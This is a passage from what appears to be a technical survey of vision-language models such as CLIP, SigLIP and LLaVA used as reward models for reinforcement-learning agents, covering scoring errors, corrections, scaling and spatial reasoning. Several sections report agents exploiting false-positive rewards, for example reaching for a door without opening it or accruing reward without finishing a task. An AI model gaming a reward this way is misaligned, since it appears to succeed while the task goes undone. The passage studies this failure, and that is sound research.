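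The last column matters because a guess can produce a false positive reward. When the frames showed only one of the two actions, MiniCPM-V4.7 correctly answered "unclear" 1.5% of the time. Several open models named an order even after correctly answering, in a separate question, that one action was missing. If such a model scored the goal "wipe the table, then put down the cup", an agent that only wiped the table might get credit for both steps.

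Reasoning before answering helped overall, but Feng and colleagues found that it could also mislead. In some tests, the first frame already showed the result of one action, so the action might have happened before the recording or not at all. The open models that reasoned first correctly withheld an answer in only 11–57% of these cases, compared with 80–94% for the closed models. A reward model could make a similar error if the goal is to turn on a lamp first and the lamp is already on when the robot's episode starts.

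*Caved or Convinced* (2026) points out that even a perfect model needs frames that show both actions. If a program takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a one-minute episode, the frames are 3.75 seconds apart, and a two-second action falls between them almost half the time. In a simulator, the user can render more frames, but each episode then takes more compute.

Finer differences in motion were still difficult for the best models of 2025. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pairs videos that show the same things but differ in timing or movement, such as shaking a cup and holding it still. A model passes a pair if it answers two questions correctly for both videos. Guessing would pass 6.3% of pairs. Gemini 3 Pro passed 48.2%, GPT-5 passed 46.3% and people passed 98.2%. Most models received one frame per second, which may hide fast movement, and newer models may well do better.

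Small open models sometimes encode information about the order of frames but fail to use it in their answers. Luan and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on clips of things speeding up or slowing down. A linear classifier using the model's internal vectors distinguished the two with 83–84% accuracy, but the model itself chose correctly only 52% of the time. After training on 4,000 synthetic clips whose labels depended on frame order, it chose correctly 90% of the time. The same training with shuffled frames left it near chance.

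A model's accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. A reward model usually judges one description by itself, whereas many benchmarks let the model compare alternatives. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B both ways on the same videos. The model was right 64% of the time when asked which event came first, but only 52% when it scored the true and reversed descriptions separately. It distinguished correct events from wrong ones more than 90% of the time with either method.

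To find out why, Choi and colleagues split the scores of the true description, *s*⁺, and the reordered one, *s*⁻, into two parts:

$$s^{+}=b+\frac{\delta}{2},\qquad s^{-}=b-\frac{\delta}{2}$$

Here *b* is the level that both descriptions share for a given video, and δ is the preference for the true order. Across videos, *b* varied about twice as much as δ. A reward compares different episodes under the same sentence, so an episode with the steps in the wrong order can outscore a correct one just because its *b* is higher. *b* may vary less among episodes from one simulator, since they look more alike than unrelated videos.

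The researchers then trained the model to score true descriptions above reordered ones, using descriptions the model had written itself. Across three test sets, the average probability that a true description outscored a reordered one rose from 72% to 79%. Without a training term that protects event recognition, it reached 84%, but the average probability that a description of the correct events outscored one with wrong events was 88%, compared with 92% when the term was included.

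## How scoring errors mislead a learning agent, and what corrections achieve

A model that ranks almost every pair of images correctly can still be a poor reward. Accuracy tests use images chosen in advance, but a learning agent produces its own images and returns to whatever scores highest. One wrong pose with a high score is enough to mislead the agent if it can reach that pose.

In the earlier example with a margin of 0.04, a randomly chosen kneeling frame outscores a randomly chosen non-kneeling frame about 92% of the time. But early in training, the agent might produce a million non-kneeling frames and only a hundred kneeling ones. If the scores were independent, the highest non-kneeling score would be about 0.007 above the highest kneeling score. Agents don't sample frames at random, but they do move towards the highest scores they have found.

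*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. An agent trained with a zero-shot VLM reward had to open a door. It moved its gripper to where the gripper would be after opening the door, but never touched the handle. The arm stayed there and never opened the door during training.

A reward can be highest in the right place and still be too flat or too irregular to learn from. If the score rises and falls along the way, the agent can get stuck on a small peak where every move lowers its reward. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (Adeniji, Xie and colleagues, 2023) plots the scores of three models, including CLIP, while an expert performs simulated tasks. Even on these successful runs, the scores were very noisy and did not rise smoothly.

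### Why false positives may do more harm

A reward model gives a false positive when it rewards behaviour that does not do the task, and a false negative when it fails to reward behaviour that does. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, argue that false positives do more harm. A false negative leaves the agent no worse off than it would be without the model, while a false positive encourages it to repeat the wrong behaviour.

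Their theoretical argument treats the VLM's reward as a guess *h*(*s*) of how much reward the agent can still earn from state *s*. It builds on an earlier result that limits how much an agent can lose by learning from such a guess. Apart from a constant factor, the limit is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

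Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest expected total of true reward that any policy can achieve from state *s*, and *Ṽ*\*(*s*) is the corresponding maximum when the reward includes the guess. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and a smaller β gives the guess more influence.

The first sum covers the states that the best policy visits. A guess that is too low raises this sum, but only by a limited amount, because the guess can't fall below zero. The second sum covers the states that the agent visits. A guess that is too high raises this sum, and the agent seeks out such states, so the errors can add up over an episode.

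This argument compares upper limits on the loss, which may be far from the actual losses. Also, the second sum is guaranteed to be at or below zero only if, in every state, some action leads to a reward and a next guess that together justify the current guess. A missed success in the next state can break this condition too, so the theory does not show that false negatives are safe.

### Altered instructions and simulated errors

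Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and X-CLIP, a related model for video, on recordings of expert play with matching instructions, so their results are only indirect evidence about zero-shot rewards. They had 80,000 training pairs for the games Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. Without fine-tuning, CLIP would probably do worse on the crude graphics of these games, but it might do better in a realistic scene.

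The models were tested on matching pairs of recordings and instructions with one side altered. Some recordings were played backwards, and some instructions were changed to "do not" do the task. In other tests, two recordings and their two instructions were joined, then one side was put in the wrong order or cut in half. The altered pairs still got high scores, even though the fine-tuning had used similar pairs as wrong answers. Most of these scores are clear errors, but if a recording shows two steps and the instruction asks only for the first, the agent has arguably done what it was told.

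The fine-tuned models looked much better on ordinary test pairs. For Crafter, Huang and colleagues report a precision of 0.98, which would mean only 2% of the rewards were false, yet the agents did poorly. But that precision does not fit their other figures. Together with their recall of 0.97, it implies an accuracy of at least 95.5%, and they report 94.7%. Their accuracy, recall and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fit a precision of about 0.76, so nearly a quarter of the rewards may have been false. That would make the agents' poor performance less surprising.

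In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player collects keys and escapes from rooms, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs. False negatives were also common, especially in Minigrid, where the agent moves through a simple grid of rooms and must touch objects in a given order.

Because real models make both kinds of error at once, Huang and colleagues also simulated each separately. In one comparison, they either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added small false ones over the same percentage of the map. The false rewards did more damage, but the same percentage may produce far more false rewards than missing ones, so the two amounts of error are not equal.

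Another simulation in Montezuma's Revenge gives clearer evidence. All the agents in the table received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and most also received rewards for following a list of instructions. The program computed these rewards from the game's internal data, without a VLM. The last column is the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the agent learns faster.

| Instruction rewards | Agents reaching the exit | Area under the curve |
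|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct | 100% | 0.608 |
| Correct, plus small rewards near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| For any instruction, in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

An agent with no instruction rewards, which is equivalent to one whose reward model misses every success, did far better than the agents with false rewards. In the last row, agents could earn the reward for the final instruction, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens it, and they kept going to the door. Following every instruction would still have earned the highest total, but the false rewards kept the agents from learning to do so.

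The researchers chose where to put the false rewards and how large to make them. They acknowledge that tasks with such rare true rewards may exaggerate the harm.

### Rewarding only confident matches

Huang and colleagues propose a binary reward to reduce false positives. They collect scores for pairs that are known to match and set a threshold *q* that about 90% of them pass. When the agent's score for instruction *k* reaches the threshold, it gets

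$$r=\max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{score}\ge q]-p_k,\;0\big)$$

The first term is 1 if the score passes and 0 otherwise. The penalty *p*ₖ is the share of time steps at which that instruction's score passed during the previous round of training. For example, if "climb the ladder" passed 30% of the time, a new match earns 0.7. The program then moves on to the next instruction, so the agent can't collect the same reward repeatedly.

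The table shows agents' scores with the original and corrected rewards. Each score combines the success rates on all of a game's subtasks. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
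| CLIP, single frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Single frame, threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Single frame, threshold and penalty | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Single frame, threshold, penalty and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| Several frames, threshold, penalty and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Adding the uncorrected CLIP rewards made the agent perform worse in Minigrid and Crafter and made little difference in Montezuma's Revenge. The threshold alone more than doubled the Minigrid score, and the penalty raised it further. In Montezuma's Revenge, the corrected rewards helped most when combined with the novelty bonus, presumably because they were too rare to guide the agent by themselves.

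In Crafter, the penalty hurt performance because it reduces rewards for anything that happens often, and the agent has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive. No version with CLIP rewards matched the agent that had only the game's own reward, partly because the instructions were a fixed list that did not cover events such as a zombie attack.

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* reports a more favourable result. It used CLIP models without fine-tuning and found no reward hacking (a falling true reward while the CLIP reward rises) within its training budget. But its reward already included a threshold and could be given only once per episode. Its tasks were also easier to judge from an image than a long series of instructions is.

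The two results are therefore compatible. Longer training might still have exposed a problem, because a false positive earns the same reward as a real success and discounting gives more weight to whichever comes sooner. Rocamonde and colleagues left the effect of such optimisation pressure to future work, and they advise independent monitoring of agents trained on automatic rewards.

### Adding a baseline prompt

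Goal-baseline regularisation, the optional correction that Rocamonde and colleagues offer for the CLIP reward, needs only one more sentence. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline prompt is "a humanoid robot". Let **g**, **b** and **s** be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the current frame, each scaled to length 1. The reward is

$$R(s)=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\big\|^2$$

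where *L* is the straight line through **b** and **g**, and proj moves **s** to the nearest point on that line. The user chooses α. At 0, the formula gives the ordinary CLIP reward. At 1, it ignores every difference between frames except their position along the line from baseline to goal.

Suppose the goal is (1, 0, 0), the baseline is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and two frames are (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both frames have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the goal. Full projection moves the first to (0.96, 0.12, 0), close to the goal, and the second to (0.72, 0.84, 0), farther from the goal than the baseline is. Their rewards become about 0.99 and 0.61.

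The first frame gains because it differs from the goal mainly in its third coordinate, which is 0 in both prompts. In a real scene, that coordinate might reflect the colour of the floor, which the reward should ignore, or it might reflect something that matters, as a third frame shows.

| Frame | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
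| (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The frame (0, 0, 1) has no similarity to the goal, yet full projection (α = 1) gives it a reward of 0.95. At this setting, the reward depends only on the frame's similarity to the goal prompt minus its similarity to the baseline prompt, so a frame that matches neither can score well. The correction can therefore create false positives as well as remove them, which may be why intermediate values of α usually worked better than 0 or 1.

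On human-labelled frames of the kneeling task, regularisation reduced the EPIC distance between the CLIP reward and the labels. This task could not show whether regularisation also produces better agents, because the humanoid had already learned to kneel perfectly without it. If two poses, such as crossed arms and plain standing, have nearly the same image embedding, a second prompt can do little to separate them.

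Regularising the reward with a baseline prompt did not help in Meta-World. Fu and colleagues trained agents on a zero-shot VLM reward alone, and the agents failed at all ten tasks with or without the baseline prompt.

### Rewarding the change since the first frame

Another correction compares changes instead of single frames. Adeniji and colleagues tested a CLIP version based on the method that Cui and colleagues used to find frames of a goal in robot recordings. Each task has a prompt for the wanted action and one for its opposite, such as "close microwave" and "open microwave". If **v**ₜ is the current frame, **v**₀ the first frame, **p** the wanted prompt and **p**₀ its opposite, the reward is

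$$r_t=(\mathbf{v}_t-\mathbf{v}_0)\cdot(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{p}_0)=\mathbf{v}_t\cdot(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{p}_0)-\mathbf{v}_0\cdot(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{p}_0)$$

The last term stays the same throughout an episode, so subtracting the first frame does not change which later frame scores highest. Only the second prompt affects the ranking. This makes the method very similar to full goal-baseline regularisation, with the opposite action as the baseline.

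For goals given as pictures, Cui and colleagues used cosine similarity between the two changes. The first frame does matter there, because it cancels out parts of the scene that stay still, such as the kitchen walls. But cosine similarity ignores the size of a change, so a door open a crack could score as high as one that is wide open if both change the embedding in the same direction.

The method also depends on little else moving. In hand-held videos of people opening things, CLIP was only slightly better than random at finding the right frames, even when the goal was given as an image.

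Adeniji and colleagues considered all these rewards too noisy to teach a task, so they used them only for pretraining, in which the agent explores before it has a specific task to learn. In their main method, LAMP, 10% of the pretraining reward comes from the scores of R3M, a model trained on first-person videos of people, and the other 90% is a novelty bonus. The agent then learns the actual task from a hand-written reward, which can correct bad habits from pretraining.

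In simulated robot-arm tasks, this pretraining worked about as well as or better than pretraining on novelty alone. The CLIP version also did reasonably well in a test of picking up a cup.

The sentences may have contributed less than these results suggest. Without the novelty bonus, pretraining on snippets of Shakespeare prepared the agent to pick up a cup about as well as pretraining on relevant instructions did. With the bonus, the relevant instructions worked much better. LAMP can therefore make some use of a noisy reward, but the user still has to write a reward for the final task.

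### Training a small correction

Fu and colleagues keep the VLM frozen and add two small neural networks, one after the image encoder and one after the text encoder. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two networks' outputs. The agent also receives a task reward of 1 when it succeeds, and the VLM reward is weighted a twentieth as much.

The two networks learn from the agent's own attempts. For a frame *o*⁺ that should score higher than another frame *o*⁻, the training loss is

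$$\max\big(0,\;r(o^-)-r(o^+)+\delta\big)$$

This loss is zero once the better frame's score is at least δ higher than the other's. Frames from successful episodes should outscore frames from failed ones, and later frames in a successful episode should outscore earlier ones. Before the first success, the method can instead rank frames by how close their image embeddings are to the embedding of a goal image.

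An agent stuck at a false positive might never succeed, leaving the networks with no successful episodes to learn from. A second agent, which learns only from the task reward, therefore takes turns controlling the arm until the system has collected enough successful frames. Fu and colleagues tested the system on the ten Meta-World tasks, mostly with LIV, a vision-language model made for robot control. The table shows average success over five training runs per task.

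| Training signal | Average success |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 37% |
| Zero-shot VLM reward only | 0% |
| Task reward and uncorrected LIV reward | 28% |
| The same, with a second agent taking turns | 54% |
| The same, with the trained networks | 70% |
| The same, with a goal picture as well | 76% |

Adding the uncorrected LIV reward lowered the average success rate from 37% to 28%. The full method raised the rate to 76%, but more than half of that improvement came from the second agent, which helps the arm escape bad positions and doesn't change the reward model. With CLIP in place of LIV, the full method raised success from 38% to 70%.

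The gains were smaller when the goal's position changed between episodes. The success rate was 49.8% with the task reward alone, 57.4% with the second agent, and 64.6% with the full method. It remained at 0% in every test for two tasks, inserting a peg and picking up and placing an object. Both need several steps, and the agents never had a success to learn from.

### What new information costs

A user can write a baseline prompt and an opposite prompt without seeing the agent act, so the reward stays zero-shot. But these prompts only reweight what the embeddings already contain. The binary reward also reweights existing scores, and setting its threshold requires examples known to be correct.

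The networks in *FuRL*, like the linear map that helped CLIP link colours to shapes, learn from labelled outcomes which parts of the embeddings matter. They can recover a distinction that the cosine similarity ignores, but not one that the image encoder has lost. They also need a success signal for each task, so the reward is no longer zero-shot. Someone still has to write the success test that the VLM was supposed to replace.

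A better prompt can add information without training any network. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B, a generative VLM, to assess from video whether a robot had succeeded. When the task was to place a nut on a peg, an agent trained on the zero-shot assessments collected more and more reward without ever succeeding.

Their method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before the agent starts to learn. The program cuts a few expert demonstrations into clips that end before or after success. A second VLM sees examples of the first one's mistakes and proposes a new wording, and the program keeps the wording if it improves

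$$\text{share of failures recognised}+0.01\times\text{share of successes recognised}$$

The researchers give successes a small weight because they think false positives do more harm than false negatives. With this weighting, a prompt that makes the model always answer "no" is useless but still scores 1.00, so they repeat the search ten times and keep the best result.

In a can-moving task, three demonstrations were enough to reduce the false positive rate from 26.1% to zero, but the share of real successes the model recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. The wording's score on the formula's scale improved from 0.749 to 1.007, only just above that of the useless prompt. Agents still learned better with the new wording, and when a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, they matched agents trained on a hand-written test for success.

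These error rates come from the same demonstrations that the search used, so they may be too low for new videos. The failures in those demonstrations are all moments before an expert had finished, so they don't include the strange positions that a learning agent might discover. The prompt also stays fixed once learning begins. *FuRL*, in contrast, keeps updating its networks on the agent's failed attempts, so it can lower the score of a false positive after the agent has found it, but only because it has a true success signal.

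Some of the new instructions also no longer described the scene correctly. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because that matched how the VLM perceived it. Such a prompt may produce accurate scores for the demonstrations, but a user can no longer read it to check what the agent is learning to do.

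## What larger CLIP models add

With a large enough CLIP model as the reward model, a humanoid that had never learned to kneel did so successfully every time. Larger models are also better at matching two colours to two objects and at counting small groups. But they are barely better at handling negation, and they still can't tell left from right.

### Kneeling with four CLIP models

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid to kneel using rewards from four CLIP models, with two training runs for each. The smallest, RN50, is one of OpenAI's original models. The other three come from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains its own versions on public web images. The success rate was 0% for agents trained with RN50, ViT-L-14 or ViT-H-14, and 100% for agents trained with ViT-bigG-14, the largest public CLIP model at the time.

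The reward itself improved gradually as the models grew. Its EPIC distance from the human labels fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size reduced the distance by roughly the same amount. The scores of kneeling and non-kneeling frames also moved further apart. Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that model size can be used to predict the quality of the reward, but not the point at which an agent starts to succeed.

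### How gradual improvement can lead to sudden success

The earlier invented example shows how this can happen. In it, the agent has produced a million non-kneeling frames and a hundred kneeling ones, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores are independent, the best non-kneeling frame scores about 0.097 above its group's average, and the best kneeling frame scores about 0.050 above its own. A kneeling frame therefore gets the highest score only if the kneeling average exceeds the non-kneeling average by more than about 0.047.

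Suppose each larger model adds 0.01 to the margin. The EPIC distances in the table assume that half the test frames show kneeling.

| Margin | EPIC distance | Chance that a non-kneeling frame outscores a kneeling one | Best kneeling score minus best non-kneeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 36% | −0.037 |
| 0.02 | 0.53 | 24% | −0.027 |
| 0.03 | 0.45 | 14% | −0.017 |
| 0.04 | 0.38 | 8% | −0.007 |
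| 0.05 | 0.33 | 4% | +0.003 |

The EPIC distance changes no faster between the last two rows than between the others. But an agent that settled on the highest-scoring pose it found would fail with the first four models and succeed with the fifth.

Real agents don't draw frames independently, so the exact threshold means little, but the general point still holds. The agent's final pose depends on which of several poses scores highest, and a small change in the scores can change which one does. Learning then amplifies the change, since an agent that gets more reward for kneeling will kneel more often and get better at it.

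The definition of success may also exaggerate the jump. An episode counts as a success only if the humanoid kneels for at least half of it, so a small improvement could turn many failures into successes. But Rocamonde and colleagues saw a stark difference between the two largest models in the raw ratings too, which record how long the humanoid knelt.

The smaller models may instead have given kneeling the highest reward but made it too hard for the agent to find. The success rates can't distinguish this failure of learning from a wrong reward. With the simulator's original graphics and camera, even the largest model reached only 36%. Intermediate success rates are therefore possible, and the model size needed for kneeling would probably change with the graphics.

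### Whether larger models teach more tasks

Rocamonde and colleagues expect larger and more capable models to overcome most of CLIP's limitations as a reward model, but their evidence is narrow. They write that the other successful poses also required the largest model, but they report success rates by model size only for kneeling. The humanoid did not learn to cross its arms even with the largest model.

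The four models differ in more than size. RN50 has an older type of image encoder and different training data from the other three. The researchers also tuned the learning algorithm in preliminary experiments on kneeling. If they used the largest model for this, the settings may have suited that model best.

The EPIC distances may also make the smaller models look better than they are, because the frames one researcher labelled all came from a training run with the largest model. This could be another reason the models differed only modestly in EPIC distance but completely in success.

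*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* compared models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a larger set of goals, using recordings from Playhouse, the simulated home. For each model, the team varied the threshold for giving a reward and measured precision (the share of rewards that were correct) and recall (the share of successes that earned a reward). Larger models achieved better combinations of the two. Agents trained with the larger models also earned more true reward on goals held out of training.

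The team reports no sudden jump like the one for kneeling, perhaps because these results combine many goals. If each goal becomes learnable at a different model size, the average will rise gradually. The models also used two image encoder designs, so size may not explain the whole improvement. The results don't show which goals benefited, and better object recognition alone could have raised the average.

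### Colours and counting

Tests that run contrastive models without an agent cover more abilities. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) tested 20 models on realistic generated images, after automatic checks removed images that did not match their captions. Each model had to choose the correct caption over versions that swapped the objects' colours, or swapped the objects in a phrase such as "a monitor to the left of a bicycle". The table gives the percentage of correct choices for objects on a white background.

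| Model | Colours of two objects | Colours of three objects | Positions of two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 57.3 | 13.9 | 53.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 54.9 | 15.0 | 55.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 70.6 | 15.9 | 58.2 |
| SigLIP 2 Base | 72.9 | 18.3 | 57.8 |
| SigLIP 2 Large | 73.2 | 18.0 | 59.1 |
| SigLIP 2 Giant | 74.0 | 18.8 | 57.4 |

ViT-H/14 is much better than the smaller CLIP models at matching two colours to two objects, so single-vector models can still improve somewhat despite the geometric argument against a perfect CLIP. But SigLIP 2 improves by only about one point from Base to Giant, and even its Base version beats ViT-H/14. Sbrolli and colleagues attribute the SigLIP models' advantage to their training data and loss function together. With three objects, none of the models in the table does much better than guessing.

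A user might therefore gain more from changing model family than from choosing a larger model. But the best family depends on the test, since SigLIP did worse than the original CLIP on Kang and colleagues' binding tests. Their scaling analysis varies the amount of training data for their add-on scorer, not the size of the CLIP model.

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied scale more systematically by testing 32 OpenCLIP models. The models differed in size, the number of training images (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and the number of examples processed during training (3, 13 or 34 billion). The table gives accuracy for one model of each size.

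| OpenCLIP model | Counting | Negation | Position | Before or after an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 11.1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 30.6 | 58.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.1 | 12.7 | 27.7 | 55.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.1 | 12.3 | 28.4 | 52.0 |
| ViT-g/14 | 59.0 | 12.7 | 28.4 | 52.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 26.0 | 59.0 |

Counting improved slowly with training compute. Kamath and colleagues estimate that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more compute. The models chose among captions such as "3 light bulbs", with numbers from 2 to 10. The test images came from the collection that OpenCLIP trained on, so accuracy may be lower on new images, including simulator frames.

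More data can still help with things that captions rarely name. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained SigLIP models on 1, 10 and 100 billion different image-text pairs. Each model was trained on 100 billion examples, so the smaller datasets were repeated. For the largest model, going from 10 to 100 billion pairs reduced the error in naming ImageNet objects only from 25.6% to 24.9%. The error in identifying where in the world a household scene was photographed fell from 59.1% to 53.7%.

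A CLIP reward might therefore gain from such data when the goal involves an object uncommon on the English-language web. The study did not directly test binding, position, counting or negation, so it can't show whether these improve at that scale.

### Negation and left-right relations

The negation scores in Kamath and colleagues' table are below chance because CLIP tends to ignore the word "not". For each image, the model had to choose among four captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red". Three named a property the object had, and one named a property it lacked. A model that ignores "not" will usually pick a caption naming a property the object has, which is wrong. The error rate improved only very slightly with scale, staying at about 87%.

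*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* also found no improvement in handling negation from ViT-B to ViT-H, or with SigLIP. If the goal is "a table with no cup", a larger CLIP may recognise the cup more reliably and still give a higher reward when the cup is there.

Telling left from right has proved even harder. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten encoders on photographs of two objects. In each test, the encoder had to pick which of a photograph and its mirror image matched a caption. After correction for a general preference for unflipped photographs, accuracy was 47–51%, where guessing gives 50%. Three sizes of SigLIP 2 scored 49.0%, 50.5% and 50.0%, from smallest to largest.

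The information was often present in the image embedding. Let **v** be the embedding of a photograph, **v**′ that of its mirror image and **p** that of the caption. The difference between their scores is

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{v}'\cdot\mathbf{p}=(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}')\cdot\mathbf{p}$$

so only **v** − **v**′ can affect which one wins. From this difference, a trained linear classifier could tell which object was on the left 77–99% of the time. But the direction that separates "left" captions from "right" captions was almost perpendicular to the one that the classifier used, so the cosine similarity could not make use of it.

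Rewording the prompt is unlikely to solve this. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for a pair that could distinguish left from right. They found a pair that worked for only one encoder, and its accuracy on new photographs was typically 68%. In cluttered photographs, a linear classifier could no longer recover the relation from the image embedding.

The vectors for individual image patches still contained the relation. If patch *j* of *N* has horizontal position *x*ⱼ, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and vector **u**ⱼ, the program calculates

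$$m(\text{object})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j\,(\mathbf{u}_j\cdot\mathbf{p}_{\text{object}})$$

The value *m* is higher when the patches matching an object's name are further right. For "a cup to the left of a plate", the program adds a suitably scaled *m*(plate) − *m*(cup) to the usual score.

The researchers tested this on a collection of 118,287 photographs, comparing images that show the same kinds of objects in opposite arrangements.

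| Encoder | Usual score | With patch positions |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 Base | 52.2% | 93.8% |
| SigLIP 2 Large | 52.5% | 95.2% |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 52.7% | 96.2% |

The larger encoders therefore represent positions slightly better, but the usual score barely reflects it. The new score needs no training, so a reward based on it would still be zero-shot. But the program must first identify the two objects and the relation in the prompt, and it can't handle several objects of the same kind. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou did not use the score to train an agent.

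### Hard negatives and richer captions

Changing what a model is trained on can help where making it larger does not. Hard-negative training uses wrong captions that are close to the right one, such as captions with two colours swapped. Sbrolli and colleagues tested three CLIP models trained this way. The best, TripletCLIP, was more accurate than an ordinary ViT-B/32 with two colours (64.2% against 55.2%), three colours (23.4% against 15.5%) and positions (65.2% against 54.3%). It beat all 20 models in the main comparison on three colours and positions, but ViT-H/14 and SigLIP 2 were still better with two colours.

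The improvement was mostly limited to the kind of mistake used in training. When the wrong captions also included repeated colours or objects, such as "a red cube and a red sphere", accuracy rose only from 34.3% to 37.5%. ViT-H/14, trained without hard negatives, reached 49.1% on the same test.

*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) argues that such training often makes models worse on natural data. Its method trains on individual concepts instead and mainly improves how well the model matches attributes to objects. Across several benchmarks, the resulting model averaged 1.7 percentage points below the best model in the comparison, which has five times as many parameters.

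Richer captions address a different cause, the lack of spatial relations, negations and counts in most captions. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, OpenCLIP's largest training set, describe a spatial relation visible in the image. About 0.1% contain a real negation and 1.7% a count, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. People leave out what seems obvious or unimportant, so someone who photographs a cat beside a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog". A larger collection of such captions has the same gaps. Adding translated captions from other languages did not fill them, and it lowered ViT-B/32's counting accuracy from 43.4% to 23.3%.

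People supply the missing information more often when asked. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 8% a spatial relation. When the instructions asked for these, 52% contained a negation and 14% a spatial relation. When asked only for longer captions, people mostly added more of what they already tended to mention.

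Better training captions seem to help CLIP with negation. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* found that even ConCLIP, a model trained specifically on negation, did 18.0% worse at finding images when the captions contained negated statements. *Know "No" Better* (2025) instead uses each image to generate a caption that correctly states what is absent. Training on these captions improved CLIP's handling of negation at every model size tested, with little or no loss in recognising objects. Because the training is general, a user could apply such a model to a new task without further training.

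The evidence for left and right is less encouraging. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 images and varied how many captions stated a spatial relation. Even when every caption stated one, the models told left from right no better than chance. Including captions with left and right swapped in the same batches did not help, nor did retraining an existing CLIP on 256,000 pairs. These experiments were tiny compared with CLIP's original training, so they do not rule out success at a larger scale.

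They also seem to conflict with the result of Koishigarina and colleagues, whose trained matrix raised CLIP's accuracy on What'sUp from 31% to 54%. But the matrix could have raised the overall score without helping CLIP distinguish left from right. The test has four possible relations (on, under, left and right), so a model that could distinguish objects side by side from objects one above the other, and guessed between the two remaining relations, would score 50%.

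## Getting rewards from models that answer in words

CLIP's image encoder summarises a frame without access to the goal prompt, so the summary may leave out a detail the goal depends on. A generative VLM processes the frame and the prompt together and answers in text, so it can check, for instance, whether the red block is on the blue one. Researchers have turned such answers into rewards in four main ways. They have asked a VLM which of two frames is better, how good an episode is, or how much of a task is complete in each frame. They have also measured the probability that a VLM answers "True" when asked whether the task is done.

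Researchers have used a VLM's comparisons and ratings to train a small reward model, which then provides rewards to agents learning by trial and error. Progress estimates and probabilities need no extra model, but researchers have mostly tested them on recorded videos.

### Processing the image and the sentence together

In LLaVA-1.5, CLIP's image encoder turns a 336-pixel image into 576 patch vectors. A small network converts them into the format of the language model's word vectors, and the language model receives patches and words as one sequence. When the model processes "to the left of", it can use both the patches that show the mug and those that show the plate.

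Li and colleagues compared this model with CLIP, with both using the same frozen image encoder. They scored each caption for LLaVA by the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes. The table gives the percentage of image pairs for which each model matched both images correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

| What distinguishes the pair | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
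|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 1.9 | 93.2 |
| On or under | 23.3 | 52.4 |
| In front or behind | 7.8 | 52.9 |
| Same words in a different order (Winoground) | 27.8 | 39.8 |

These figures are for the released LLaVA-1.5, whereas the 69% given earlier for left and right came from a version the researchers had retrained. The gain is large for left and right but modest for Winoground, whose paired captions use the same words but differ in meaning.

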